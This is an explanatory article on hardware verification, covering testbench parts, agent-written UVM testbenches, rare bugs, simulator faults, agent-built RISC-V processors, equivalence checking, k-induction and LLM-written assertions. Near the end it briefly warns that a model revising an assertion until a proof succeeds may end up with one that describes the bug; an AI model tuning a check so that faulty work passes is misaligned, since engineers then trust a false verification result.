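Lu and colleagues tried a more direct target than coverage. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on records of an agent writing tests, and compared two ways of choosing the records. Without any test-writing records, the model met all three conditions on 8 of the 619 tasks. With records chosen because their suites separated the faulty program from the reference solution, it succeeded on 14. With records chosen for their suites' verdicts on correct and wrong patches, it succeeded on 20, and with twice as many of these records, on 24. The researchers did not test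 whether the difference between 14 and 20 could be chance, but the second method also raised the average share of correct patches accepted from 44% to 50%, and of wrong patches rejected from 59% to 64%. This method requires correct and wrong patches for each training task, whereas coverage can be computed from a single program.

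## What does simulating a hardware design show?

Abdelatty and colleagues' model wrote only stimulus, but a testbench also has to compute the expected outputs and compare them with the circuit's actual outputs.

### The parts of a testbench

Take a buffer that sits between two parts of a chip and holds up to four 32-bit numbers. One side pushes numbers in and the other pops them out, and they must come out in the order they went in. A testbench for it has five main parts:

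- The stimulus is a series of operations to try. In directed testing, an engineer picks them, such as four pushes to fill the buffer. In constrained-random testing, a program draws them at random within rules, such as never popping from an empty buffer.
- The driver turns each operation into signals. For "push 7", it puts 7 on the data wires and holds the push wire at 1 for one clock tick.
- The monitor watches the wires and records what went in and what came out.
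- The reference model predicts the outputs from the recorded inputs. Here it can be a few lines of Python that add to the end of a list and remove from the front.
- The scoreboard compares the predictions with the recorded outputs and reports any difference.

Suppose the buffer wrongly drops any number equal to the one pushed just before it. The stimulus pushes 7, 7 and 9, then pops three times. The reference model predicts 7, 7, 9, but the monitor records 7, 9 and then nothing, so the scoreboard reports an error. If the stimulus had pushed 7, 8 and 9, the faulty buffer would have passed.

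Most chip companies organise testbenches this way under the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), an IEEE standard that defines the parts as reusable components. An engineer can reuse a monitor for a common type of connection in the next design that has that connection.

The scoreboard also needs a rule for which outputs to compare, and when. If the specification doesn't fix the delay, BEHAVE, the system built by Wu and colleagues, records a value only at ticks when the sender marks it as valid and the receiver is ready to take it. It then compares the recorded values with the predictions, so a correct result passes even if it arrives late. The scoreboard in *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026), a chip design for machine translation, compares every byte of output with a reference model, but skips this comparison where the result is unpredictable, such as after a test aborts a program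 midway.

Comparing how many transfers enter and leave a design can expose faults that checks on each connection miss. *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026) describes a bridge that passes transfers from one bus to another. If several transfers arrived without a pause while the receiver was busy, the bridge repeated one it had already completed. A generated scoreboard counted more transfers going out than coming in. According to the paper, a handwritten testbench had missed the fault, and so had one from a template tool, which checked only that each bus followed its own rules.

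### Testbenches written by agents

Agents can now write all of these parts, but the parts often share a mistake. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the specifications of 95 hardware designs and asked them to write a complete UVM testbench for each. The agents couldn't read the known correct RTL, called the golden design, but they could simulate their testbenches on it while they worked.

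The best of 13 combinations of agent and model was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra. It wrote testbenches for 95 designs. All of them compiled, and 90 accepted the golden design. To succeed, a testbench also had to catch ten mutants, reach 90% on each of four coverage measures, and contain a reference model that predicted the golden design's outputs exactly. Only 20 testbenches met all the conditions.

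In 26 of the 90 testbenches that accepted the golden design, the reference model made wrong predictions when the researchers supplied their own inputs. The agent had written its test inputs and the model together, so the inputs could miss the cases that the model got wrong. Qian and colleagues found one reference model that handled a memory's idle state incorrectly, even though its testbench caught all ten mutants.

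An agent testing a new chip has no golden design, one known to be correct, to practise on. When its reference model and the new design disagree, either could be wrong, so agents would probably do worse than 90 out of 95 in ordinary work.

*AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the guesswork about how software-visible registers should behave. It takes each register's address, starting value and access rules from the design's register map, a machine-readable file, instead of asking a language model to infer them. The map doesn't describe how the rest of the circuit should behave. If the designers built the registers from the same map, an error in it would also go unnoticed.

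### The odds of hitting a rare bug

Suppose a circuit takes a 32-bit number and gives a wrong output for exactly one of the 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion. A simulation tries 100,000 values at random. The chance that it tries the bad one is

1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^100,000 ≈ 100,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.0023%.

More simulation helps, but it takes time. Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, simulated a program on a processor for 3.91 hours, which works out at roughly 100,000 clock cycles per second. At one input per cycle, the single bad value would take this long to find:

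| Random inputs | Chance of trying the bad value | Time at 100,000 cycles per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0023% | 1 second |
| 1 billion | 21% | 2.8 hours |
| 12.9 billion | 95% | 36 hours |

A smaller circuit would simulate faster, but a bug that is very rare in simulation can still be common in use. If one input value in about four billion triggers the bug, a finished chip that takes a billion random inputs per second would hit that value after about four seconds on average.

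Better test inputs can help far more than longer simulation. The faulty buffer drops repeated numbers, and a random 32-bit number matches the previous one only once in 4.3 billion pushes on average. The engineer has to think of testing repeats, but with a rule that makes a tenth of pushes repeat the last number, 44 pushes give a 99% chance of at least one repeat.

Codex with GPT-6 Astra missed a case like this in one of the DVBench tasks. A network filter had to accept packets whose type field was 0x0800 in hexadecimal. One mutant ignored the last bit of the field, so it also accepted 0x0801. The agent's testbench tried various wrong types but not that one. Random selection from the 65,536 possible values would rarely pick 0x0801 either. An engineer who suspected a faulty comparison, however, would try the neighbouring value first.

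A program can sometimes calculate which input will expose a fault. BEHAVE starts with edge cases and random inputs, then uses a solver to reach branches that no test has taken. A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. If the code has a branch for the input 3,735,928,559, the solver can get that number from the branch's condition. It has less information to use when a fault affects one value that has no separate branch.

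### Bugs that need several steps

Some faults in circuits with registers appear only after a particular sequence of inputs. *VSPECTOR* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes one in XiangShan, an open-source processor that uses RISC-V, a publicly specified instruction set.

The XiangShan processor can run several virtual machines, and it stores recently used translations from their memory addresses to physical ones. The `HFENCE.GVMA` instruction can make it discard the translations of the machine whose number is in a given register. The number has 14 bits, and the specification requires the processor to ignore the reserved bits above it, but XiangShan compared 16 bits. If software supplied 0x8123, the processor found no match and kept using the old translations for machine 0x123, which it should have discarded.

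To expose this fault, a test program has to:

1. turn on address translation for virtual machines;
2. use a page of memory, so that the processor stores its translation;
3. change the translation in memory;
4. run the instruction with one of the two extra bits set;
5. use the page again.

If a random program had a 1 in 20 chance of taking each of the five steps at the right moment, about one program in 3.2 million would take them all correctly. Jia and colleagues ran DiveFuzz, a leading random tester, for 24 hours. It tried 41,984 programs on XiangShan and didn't find the fault.

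They had found it by having a language model compare the processor's code with the written specification one rule at a time, without running a simulation. Across XiangShan and another processor, CVA6, the method reported 217 violations, and the researchers judged 148 of them to be real. These came from 73 bugs, 42 of them previously unknown. The processors' developers have fixed 19 of the new bugs and confirmed 11 more, so most of the new findings have support from outside the study. DiveFuzz found two of the 73 and none of the new ones, though it found four known bugs that the language model had missed. A longer DiveFuzz run might have found more.

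Sometimes the stimulus includes the right operations but changes the signals too slowly. In another DVBench task, the agent's testbench held each input to a serial port steady for 64 clock ticks. A mutant that read the input one tick late still got the same value, so it passed.

### What the simulator leaves out

A simulator running RTL also simplifies the physical circuit. When a chip powers up, a register that hasn't been reset holds an unpredictable 0 or 1. Verilog simulators mark this value as x, for unknown, but an `if` statement whose condition is x takes the `else` branch. Suppose a controller stops when its `error` register is 1 and runs otherwise, and the designer forgot to reset that register. The controller would always run in simulation, but on some chips it would stop at power-up.

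Reference models often handle these cases badly too. Qian and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts by Codex with GPT-6 Astra. In 13 of them, the main fault was in the reference model, and 7 of those 13 faults concerned starting values or unknown signals.

Ordinary simulation also doesn't show what can happen between two parts of a chip that run on separate clocks. A signal from one part may change just as a register in the other part stores it. The physical register can then hover between 0 and 1 before it settles, and it may settle to either value. The simulator gives it a definite 0 or 1. Engineers use special circuits for these crossings and separate tools to look for places where such a circuit is missing.

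RTL simulation normally treats the logic between registers as instantaneous. In a real circuit, signals take time to pass through that logic, and if they arrive after the next clock tick, the register stores a wrong value. Engineers use timing tools to calculate these delays after deciding where each part goes on the chip. One change to Itoh and Kadomoto's processor made a signal arrive 0.291 nanoseconds late in a clock cycle of about 7.7 nanoseconds, so the agents had to restructure the change.

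### Faults in the simulator

The simulator can have bugs of its own. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (Zheng, Qu and Lyu, 2026) used GPT-4 to write SystemVerilog designs with rarely used language features, then ran them on the simulators Verilator, Icarus Verilog and ModelSim. It reports 16 bugs, 15 of them new. In most cases, a simulator accepted illegal code or failed to give a warning, but three bugs in Verilator produced wrong results without any error message.

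One of the three involves two lines that the language standard requires a simulator to run in order:

```verilog
result = a + accum;
accum = b;
```

If a is 1, b is 5 and `accum` still holds 10, the result should be 11. According to Zheng and colleagues, Verilator used the new value of `accum` and returned 6. They filed reports with the two open-source projects but don't say whether the maintainers agreed.

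A majority vote among simulators can be wrong. SystemVerilog has a type of block, `always_ff`, for describing registers, and if one of these blocks writes to a variable, no other block may. Verilator and Icarus accepted code that broke this rule. Only ModelSim rejected it, as the standard requires.

Correct simulators can also produce different results for the same design. Suppose one block of code adds 1 to a counter on a clock tick, and another block checks on the same tick whether the counter has reached 255. The standard doesn't specify which block runs first, so the check may use the old or the new count. A design with this flaw can pass on one simulator and fail on another.

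### Processors built by agents

For a processor, the usual reference model is an instruction-set simulator, a program that carries out instructions one at a time. A real processor overlaps instructions to save time, so the two don't match at every clock cycle. Testers compare them each time the processor finishes an instruction, checking which register it changed and to what value.

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that an agent built by their company, Verkor, designed a small RISC-V processor in 12 hours from a 219-word list of requirements. Verkor gave the agent Spike, a widely used instruction-set simulator, and told it to write a testbench that compared the processor with Spike.

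The comparison exposed at least one real fault. A test program contained a jump that should have skipped the instructions after it. The program's third register write put 0x3224 into x2 in the Spike simulator, but 0x300c into x5 in the new processor, which had already fetched one of the skipped instructions and failed to cancel it. The agent traced the wrong value back through the recorded signals to the logic that should have cancelled the instruction.

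Spike is the independent part of this check, since people outside Verkor wrote it. The agent wrote the testbench, and the results come from Verkor itself. Krishna and colleagues name two of the programs that the processor ran correctly, MD5 and the speed benchmark CoreMark. Their title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but they don't describe any test with Linux.

The reported clock speed of 1.48 GHz comes from timing tools applied to a layout, not from a manufactured chip, and it falls short of the 1.6 GHz that Verkor asked for. Agreement with Spike doesn't show that a processor is fast. Without an explicit limit on clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower design. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Verkor also acknowledges an objection from others in the industry that the agent's language models may have been trained on open RISC-V processors. This would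 make the achievement less impressive, but it wouldn't affect whether the processor works.

Under human supervision, Itoh and Kadomoto's agents turned a simple RISC-V processor into one that can handle three instructions at once and run them out of order. The functional tests checked each finished instruction against a Python model written for the project. The agents then loaded promising versions onto an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like another circuit, to check the design on physical hardware as well.

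Running CoreMark 8,000 times took 3.91 hours in simulation. On the FPGA, it took 24.5 minutes, including the time to prepare the circuit. If the circuit was already prepared, loading it and collecting the result took about 27.5 seconds.

The longer runs changed the decision about one feature the agents had added. This was a more elaborate branch predictor, which guesses where a program will go next. It saved clock cycles in a test of 10 CoreMark iterations, and the saving lasted through iteration 237. At iteration 238, the processor entered a slower state and stayed there, because another predictor had begun delaying a memory read and could never stop. Over 8,000 iterations, the new version needed 9.98% more cycles than the old one. Comparing instruction results could not have revealed the slowdown, because the results were still correct.

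Itoh and Kadomoto made the measurements themselves, but the FPGA and simulator results provide some check on each other. For the slower version, a full simulation gave the same cycle count as the FPGA. Before accepting a final design, they required a full simulation and two FPGA runs to produce the same program output. This agreement is also evidence that bugs in the simulator, Verilator, did not affect those runs.

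An instruction-set simulator can also leave out the behaviour being tested. RISC-V processors have counters for events such as cache misses, and a counter that overflows should trigger an interrupt. XiangShan's developers have confirmed a bug that lost this interrupt if software wrote to a certain register in the same clock cycle as the overflow. Spike and XiangShan's own reference simulator, NEMU, keep these counters at zero, which the specification allows, so the counters never overflow there. A correct interrupt from the processor would therefore look like an error when compared with NEMU. To avoid these false alarms, XiangShan's testbench copies the interrupt bit from the processor into NEMU, so the two always agree on that bit, even when the processor is wrong.

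### Bugs that pass every test

Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, looked for bugs that a mature, professionally used kind of testbench would let through. They chose four blocks from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and used the project's own UVM testbenches unchanged. All four scoreboards left some of the documented behaviour unchecked:

| Block | What the scoreboard compares | What it leaves out |
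|---|---|---|
| Pulse-width modulator | Pulses that have the expected period | Phase delay, pulses that are always on or off, and any pulse with the wrong period |
| Pattern generator | The data bits sent | The timing of its clock divider and the output levels when idle |
| SPI host, which communicates with other chips | The bytes sent and received | The timing of the signal that selects a chip |
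| Random-number generator | The generated bits and the command status | The alert signals |

The first gap is especially awkward because if a bug changes a pulse's period, the scoreboard discards that pulse as unexpected without comparing it, and the test passes.

GPT-4o-mini inserted 564 bugs, each a change to a single line. Of these, 241 passed every test. The researchers then removed duplicates, changes that didn't affect the design's behavior, and changes whose effect never reached an output during the tests, along with cases that the proof tool couldn't settle or that caused technical problems. This left 68 bugs that had changed the outputs during the tests without causing a failure.

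To find out which of the 68 broke a stated requirement, the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 and a formal proof tool:

1. They reran selected tests and recorded every signal in the block at every clock tick. One short test of the pulse-width modulator produced about 20 million values, so they compressed the record into descriptions such as "counts up by one".
2. The model read this record and the documentation, but not the RTL, and listed behaviour that seemed to contradict the documentation.
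3. In a separate step, the model turned each contradiction into assertions. It saw an excerpt of the RTL for signal names and conditions, but took the required behaviour from the documentation.
4. The proof tool tried to prove each assertion or find a sequence of inputs that broke it.
5. If it found such a sequence, the model wrote a UVM test to reproduce it.

The researchers counted a bug as confirmed only if an assertion failed on the buggy design and the tool proved it on the original, in a proof that wasn't vacuous. By this standard, they confirmed 41 of the 68:

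| Block | Bugs examined | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse-width modulator | 24 | 15 |
| Pattern generator | 16 | 8 |
| SPI host | 16 | 14 |
| Random-number generator | 12 | 4 |

For 36 of the 41, the new test made the assertion fail in simulation while OpenTitan's scoreboard reported a pass. These are the clearest cases of a blind spot, because the test triggered the bug and the scoreboard missed it.

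With the recorded signals, the model caught 41 of the 68 bugs, compared with 11 when it wrote assertions from the documentation and signal names alone. It also noticed the effects of another 14 bugs in the recordings but failed to write assertions for them that met the standard. Some of the 27 unconfirmed bugs may not violate any stated requirement, so the method's true detection rate could be higher than 41 out of 68.

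The study doesn't measure how often real bugs escape OpenTitan's tests, because a language model wrote the bugs and each changed only one line. The researchers ran each test with a single random seed, the number that determines its random inputs, while OpenTitan normally uses more. Other seeds might have caught some of the 68. They also left out the project's shared tests of registers, alerts and bus integrity because these don't exercise the blocks' main functions.

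Using the method on a new design would take more human work. Of the 167 assertions that reached the proof tool, 86 failed on the original design, so they were false alarms. The researchers could discard them automatically because they had the design without the inserted bugs. An engineer with a new design would have to examine each failure and decide whether the design or the assertion was wrong.

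Many of the false alarms came from errors in the reference material. The model reported nine contradictions in the four original designs, and the researchers confirmed that the documentation and the RTL disagreed in all nine cases. Six were the same problem in the pattern generator, repeated across its outputs and channels. According to the documentation, disabling a channel resets it and returns its outputs to their inactive levels, but in the RTL, a channel disabled partway through a pattern stays active.

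That one disagreement caused all 31 false alarms for the pattern generator. The assertions matched the documentation, and the proof tool correctly showed that the design broke them. Someone who knows what the block is meant to do has to decide whether the documentation or the RTL should change.

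## What does formal verification of hardware prove?

The OpenTitan study used a proof tool, which turns a design into logical formulas and searches for any input that breaks a stated rule, instead of running the design on chosen inputs. If no such input exists, the rule holds for every input. In the simplest case, called equivalence checking, the rule is that a new design must give the same outputs as a trusted one.

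### Searching for an input that makes two circuits differ

These three circuits should each output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In Verilog, `^` means "one but not both", `|` means "or", `&` means "and", and `~` means "not".

```verilog
assign p = a ^ b;
assign q = (a | b) & ~(a & b);
assign r = a | b;
```

To check `q` against the trusted design `p`, the tool builds a joint circuit called a miter. The miter feeds the same `a` and `b` to both designs and has a gate that outputs 1 if their outputs differ. The tool then checks whether any input can make that gate output 1.

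| a | b | p | q | r | p and q differ | p and r differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sixth column contains only zeros, so `p` and `q` are equivalent. The last column contains a 1, so `r` is wrong, and a = b = 1 is the counterexample.

A table for two 32-bit inputs would need 2^64 rows, so the tool uses a SAT solver instead. The solver works with true-or-false variables and conditions called clauses. The gate `r = a | b` becomes three clauses: if a is 1, r is 1; if b is 1, r is 1; and if r is 1, at least one of a and b is 1.

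The solver can then find the answer without trying every row. For `p` and `r` to differ, one must be 1 and the other 0. If `r` is 0, both inputs are 0, so `p` is also 0 and this case is impossible. If `r` is 1 and `p` is 0, the inputs must be equal and at least one must be 1, so both are 1. For `q`, the same reasoning leads to a contradiction in both cases, which proves that `q` and `r` never differ.

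The manual of Yosys, an open-source program that translates Verilog into logic gates, has a small example that checks whether two circuits can ever differ. The problem has 945 variables and 2,505 clauses, and the solver prints "no model found: SUCCESS". A model here is a set of values that satisfies all the clauses, so finding none means that the two circuits never differ.

### Circuits with memory

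The output of a circuit with registers also depends on earlier inputs. The first section described two designs that output 1 in cycles 4, 8, 12 and so on: a counter that runs from 0 to 3, and a ring of four registers that passes a single 1 around. A tool can compare them by making a copy of the joint circuit for each clock cycle and passing each copy's register values to the next copy. In bounded model checking, the solver searches for a difference in the first k cycles. If it finds none, the designs agree for k cycles but could still differ in cycle k + 1.

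To cover all later cycles, the tool can use k-induction, which has two parts:

1. Base case: from the starting state, the outputs agree for the first k cycles.
2. Induction step: whenever the outputs have agreed for k cycles in a row, they also agree in the next one.

Together, the two parts prove that the outputs always agree. In the induction step, the solver can start from any combination of register values, including ones the circuit can never reach. With k = 3, it can set the counter to 0 and every register in the ring to 0. The outputs then agree for three cycles and differ in the fourth, when the counter reaches 3 but the ring has no 1 to output. The step fails even though the real circuit can never reach that starting state, because its ring always contains a 1.

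With k = 4, the induction step holds because both circuits repeat their outputs every four cycles. If they agree for four cycles in a row, they must agree in the fifth. The base case also holds, since both output 0, 0, 0, 1 from the start. By examining only five cycles, the tool has proved that the designs agree in every cycle.

### What each verdict allows one to conclude

| Verdict | What follows | What remains open |
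|---|---|---|
| Proven | The outputs agree for every sequence of inputs, under the tool's assumptions | Whether the trusted design is right |
| No difference within k cycles | The outputs agree for k cycles | Everything after that |
| Counterexample from the starting state | The outputs differ on the given inputs | Which design is wrong, if either is |
| Undetermined | Nothing | Whether the outputs ever differ |

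A failed induction step belongs in the last row. It comes with a sequence of inputs and register values that looks like a counterexample, but the sequence may start from an unreachable state.

Even a complete proof of equivalence shows only that two designs agree. *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often designs that agree are also correct. Four language models from different developers each wrote up to five designs per task, and a commercial tool, JasperGold, compared them in pairs. The researchers grouped designs only when JasperGold had proven them equivalent, so an inconclusive result never counted as agreement. They then checked the largest group for each task with the task's official testbench.

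On 19 of the 70 tasks that could be evaluated, the largest group contained designs from all four models, and 18 of those 19 groups passed the testbench. On four more tasks, the largest group contained designs from three models, and only two of those groups passed. Across all 70 tasks, the largest group passed on 44.

Agreement in simulation was less reliable. When the researchers grouped the same designs using testbenches written by language models, between 43% and 84% of the groups that included designs from all four models were correct, depending on which model wrote the testbench. In one task, a weak testbench put 4 faulty encoders in the same group as 16 good ones.

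When a proven group fails, the models may have made the same mistake, or the testbench may be wrong. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) identifies benchmark problems in which the instructions specify one behaviour and the testbench checks for another. Its method proves each design against a formal contract, a precise statement of the required behaviour. None of its designs for those problems passed the testbench.

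### NotSoTiny's two very different scores

*NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, December 2025), a benchmark of real chip designs, showed how much the results of simulation and equivalence checking can differ. Its designs come from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures many people's small circuits together. In each of the 1,114 tasks, a language model received the code for a design with one module, a self-contained block, removed. The model had to write the missing module without a description of what it should do.

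The researchers first ran the testbenches that came with the designs, and 95 to 97% of the valid Verilog modules from three representative models passed. They then used Yosys to check whether the modules were equivalent to the originals. Qwen3-Coder, the best of 11 models, wrote valid Verilog in 86.8% of its attempts, but Yosys proved equivalence in only 23.4%. The next three models scored between 19% and 21%.

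The testbenches were weak. The median testbench reached about 67% code coverage and contained one assertion, and a testbench like that will pass many faulty modules. Only about 26% had more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage.

The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models. In March 2026, *VeriInteresting* tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, under both simulation and equivalence checking, but it used different tasks, so its results can't be used to update the 20% figure. It found that models trained on formally checked examples ranked near the top of the open models under equivalence checking. Models trained on testbench results scored little higher than ordinary coding models of similar size under equivalence checking, but did better under simulation.

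### How many of the failures were undecided?

The 20% would be a fair measure of correctness if every module Yosys failed to prove were wrong. Ghorab and colleagues say their method checks that the outputs agree from reset and then applies induction with k = 30. They warn that it could miss a fault that takes more than 30 cycles to appear.

The command they used, `equiv_induct`, has a different guarantee, according to its documentation, Yosys' *Equivalence checking*. It uses a "weak definition" of equivalence: once the two circuits have produced equal outputs for a given number of cycles, they will not diverge. It doesn't establish that the outputs match during those first cycles, which the documentation suggests checking by simulation. Yosys' *Use sat -tempinduct and comments for why equiv_opt not sufficient*, a note attached to a software test, likewise explains that the command performs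 only the induction half of the proof and omits the base case. Wolf (2012) labels one step a base case in the command's source code, but that step checks only whether the outputs could agree in some run, from any starting state.

The method is therefore weakest at the start of a run, not after cycle 30. A fault that appears after 1,000 cycles would make the induction step fail, because the solver can start just before the fault. But if the ring were built with the 1 in the second register instead of the first, its pulses would come one cycle early, and the induction step would still hold for k = 4. Only the base case would expose the error, in cycle 3.

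Few wrong modules probably passed because of this gap. If a reset input loads the wrong starting values, the solver can turn on the reset in the middle of a run, and the induction step then fails. The gap matters mainly for values that a circuit takes at power-up without a reset, and designers of manufactured chips can't usually rely on those.

Correct modules that Yosys couldn't prove equivalent are a bigger concern. When the induction step fails at the last allowed cycle, `equiv_induct` tries each remaining pair of signals separately and leaves the pairs it can't prove marked as unproven, which doesn't mean they differ. Suppose the original module counts up and pulses every 100 cycles, and the new one counts down and pulses in the same cycles. The new module is correct, but the proof fails with k = 30 because the solver can start the two modules from unrelated counts, so that both output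 0 for 30 cycles and then pulse at different times.

Ghorab and colleagues don't report how many failures were of this kind. They did compare each original design with itself, and kept a task only if their script could prove that the two copies matched. This reduced 3,062 tasks to 1,114, so the script failed on 64% of the designs even though the two copies were identical. Identical copies are also the easiest case, because their registers correspond one to one, so a script that passes this test may still fail to prove that a correct module built another way is equivalent to the original.

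The researchers also measured how many pieces of each original design's logic Yosys could prove the model had reproduced. Qwen3-Coder averaged 66.8%. Some of the remaining pieces must be wrong, but Yosys may have been unable to decide others. A few real differences may also concern behaviour that the model could not have inferred from the surrounding code. The 20% is therefore best read as a rough lower limit on the share of correct modules. Finding out how many were wrong would require a search for counterexamples from the starting state.

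### Correct designs with different timing

An equivalence checker can also find a real difference that doesn't matter. Like a cycle-by-cycle testbench, it rejects a multiplier that produces its result one cycle later than the trusted design, even if the specification allows either delay. It may also reject a design because of how it resets. If one design clears its registers as soon as the reset signal switches on and the other does so at the next clock tick, their outputs can differ briefly while nobody is using the circuit.

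As in simulation, designs with different timing can be compared by completed operations instead of clock cycles. MIT's *Formal Verification Recitation*, a teaching exercise, has two circuits called Alice and Bob that each add 1 to a 32-bit number. Alice produces its result in the next cycle, and Bob takes several more. The surrounding circuit sends no new number until both have finished, and the tool checks that their results match whenever both are ready. Bob initially contains a deliberate bug, and the tool finds an input that triggers it. Once the student removes the bug, the tool proves that the results always match.

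Chip companies often write a reference model in C before they write any RTL, and it can serve as the trusted side of such a comparison. A C program has no clock cycles, so somebody has to specify when the hardware's answer is due. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRTL*, have language models do this as part of writing the hardware:

1. A compiler analyses the C program and splits it into functions. The system handles the functions that others depend on first.
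2. For each function, a model writes RTL and a harness, the code that sets up the comparison. The harness gives both versions the same inputs, waits a set number of cycles and requires the outputs to match.
3. A proof tool, `hw-cbmc`, searches for inputs that make the outputs differ.
4. If it finds any, a model uses the counterexample to repair the RTL, for up to 20 rounds.

The researchers ran the system 20 times on each module of several floating-point circuits. These are the results for some of the top-level modules. HiFloat8 is an 8-bit number format for AI chips. The versions marked "with registers" spread the calculation over several cycles.

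| Module | Lines of RTL, with its parts | Passed at first attempt | Passed after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | 1,130 | 65% | 100% |
| 16-bit multiplication | 566 | 15% | 95% |
| HiFloat8 addition | 818 | 70% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 addition, with registers | 982 | 20% | 70% |
| HiFloat8 multiplication | 684 | 95% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 multiplication, with registers | 757 | 60% | 80% |

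The success rates apply only to the top module, after the system has built and checked its parts. Two parts of the 16-bit adder succeeded in only 85% and 95% of runs, so the whole adder would succeed about 81% of the time at best. But a version of the system that had to write the whole adder at once never succeeded. The counterexamples also raised the success rate on one small module from 55% to 95% of runs.

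A pass in this system depends on the harness, which a language model wrote. If the harness omitted an output or assumed that some inputs never occur, the tool would prove less than the engineer thinks. A harness that follows one operation at a time could also miss a fault that appears only when a second operation enters before the first finishes. And a proof of equivalence doesn't show that a design is fast or small. The generated HiFloat8 multiplier took 3.29 nanoseconds to produce a result, while an engineer's version took 1.78 and was smaller.

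### Proving a rule when there is no reference design

A new design often has no trusted version to compare it with. Engineers can still write individual rules as assertions and ask a tool to prove them for every reachable state, which is called model checking. Take the buffer from the previous section, which holds up to four numbers. It has a register `count` for how many it currently holds, and an output `ready` that tells the sender whether it can accept another. When the buffer is full, it must not be ready:

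```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
    count == 4 |-> !ready);
```

The first line makes the tool check the rule at every clock tick except during a reset. The arrow `|->` means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true in the same cycle.

Now suppose the designer gave `count` only two bits. It can hold the values 0 to 3, so after the fourth number arrives, it goes back to 0. The buffer then appears empty, accepts a fifth number and overwrites the first. The tool still proves the assertion, but the proof is vacuous, because `count` never equals 4 and so the rule never applies.

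A cover check exposes the problem by asking the tool to find a run in which the condition occurs:

```systemverilog
cover property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
    count == 4);
```

For the faulty buffer, the tool reports that no such run exists. With a three-bit `count`, it finds one in which the sender pushes four numbers. Assumptions about the inputs can also make a proof vacuous. If an engineer tells the tool that the sender always stops after three numbers, even a correct buffer never fills up during the proof.

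A successful cover check shows only that the condition can occur. The rule may still be too weak, for example if it requires `ready` to be 0 or 1, which is always true. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) therefore tested assertions written by GPT-5.4 against 20 faults (mutants) planted in a design. If the assertions caught fewer than 85% of the faults, GPT-5.4 was asked for stronger ones.

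On six of seven designs, the assertions eventually caught between 90% and 100% of the valid mutants. On the seventh, a memory controller, they caught 36.8% after four rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute the low figure to mutants that changed the controller's timing without any visible effect in the cycles that the proof covered. Better assertions couldn't have caught those mutants within those cycles, although a proof covering more cycles might have.

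### How well language models write assertions

An assertion can compile and still state the wrong rule. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026), an assertion must be valid code, express the intended behaviour, and refer to the right signals in the right cycles. Models often meet only the first of these requirements. *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification* (Liu, Lu and colleagues), a survey of earlier systems, reports that 98.8% of GPT-4's assertions on one benchmark were valid code. On another benchmark, base models wrote no functionally correct assertions for one class of circuits, and training raised the success rate within ten attempts to only 21.7%. Other systems in the survey did much better, with 73% correct at the first attempt on six OpenTitan designs and 89% on a common communication circuit.

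These figures come from older models and different tasks, so they don't give a current success rate. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) still lists the same kinds of mistakes among the common faults, including wrong signal names and missing timing limits.

If a trusted assertion exists, a tool can grade a new one by checking whether each implies the other. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, use this method. Suppose the requirement is an answer within eight cycles:

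| Generated assertion | Implies the requirement? | Implied by it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 cycles | Yes | No | Rejects some correct designs |
| Within 8 cycles | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Within 12 cycles | No | Yes | Accepts some wrong designs |

Without a trusted assertion to compare against, a model usually gets feedback from an attempt to prove its new assertion on the design. Mashnoor and colleagues' system makes up to three attempts and lets the model revise its assertion after each one. This helps to correct wrong names and timing. But if the design is faulty, a correct assertion should fail, and a model that keeps revising until the proof succeeds may end up with an assertion that describes the bug. To avoid this, the model needs to take the required behaviour from the specification.

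### Which designs are out of reach

Each additional bit of memory doubles a circuit's number of possible states. The buffer's four 32-bit numbers alone have 2^128 possible combinations, or about 3 followed by 38 zeros. Engineers call this growth "state explosion". Solvers avoid visiting states one by one, but Liu and colleagues note that many verification problems, including equivalence checking, are NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

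Proof time is therefore hard to predict from the size of a design. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran nine checks with four solvers. Two solvers finished all nine, but one ran out of time on three and another on four. On a small processor, the slowest solver took 44 seconds per clock cycle and the fastest took 0.044. With the fastest solver for each design, a simple buffer took 2.7 seconds per cycle and the memory controller took 0.024.

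Bounded checks can easily miss behaviour that takes many cycles to begin. The study covered 15 cycles of the buffer and 500 of the memory controller. Suppose a controller running at 100 MHz must wait 200 microseconds after power-up before its first read. That is 20,000 cycles, so a check of the first 500 would not include any reads. Engineers can verify a version with a shorter wait, but the proof then applies to that modified design.

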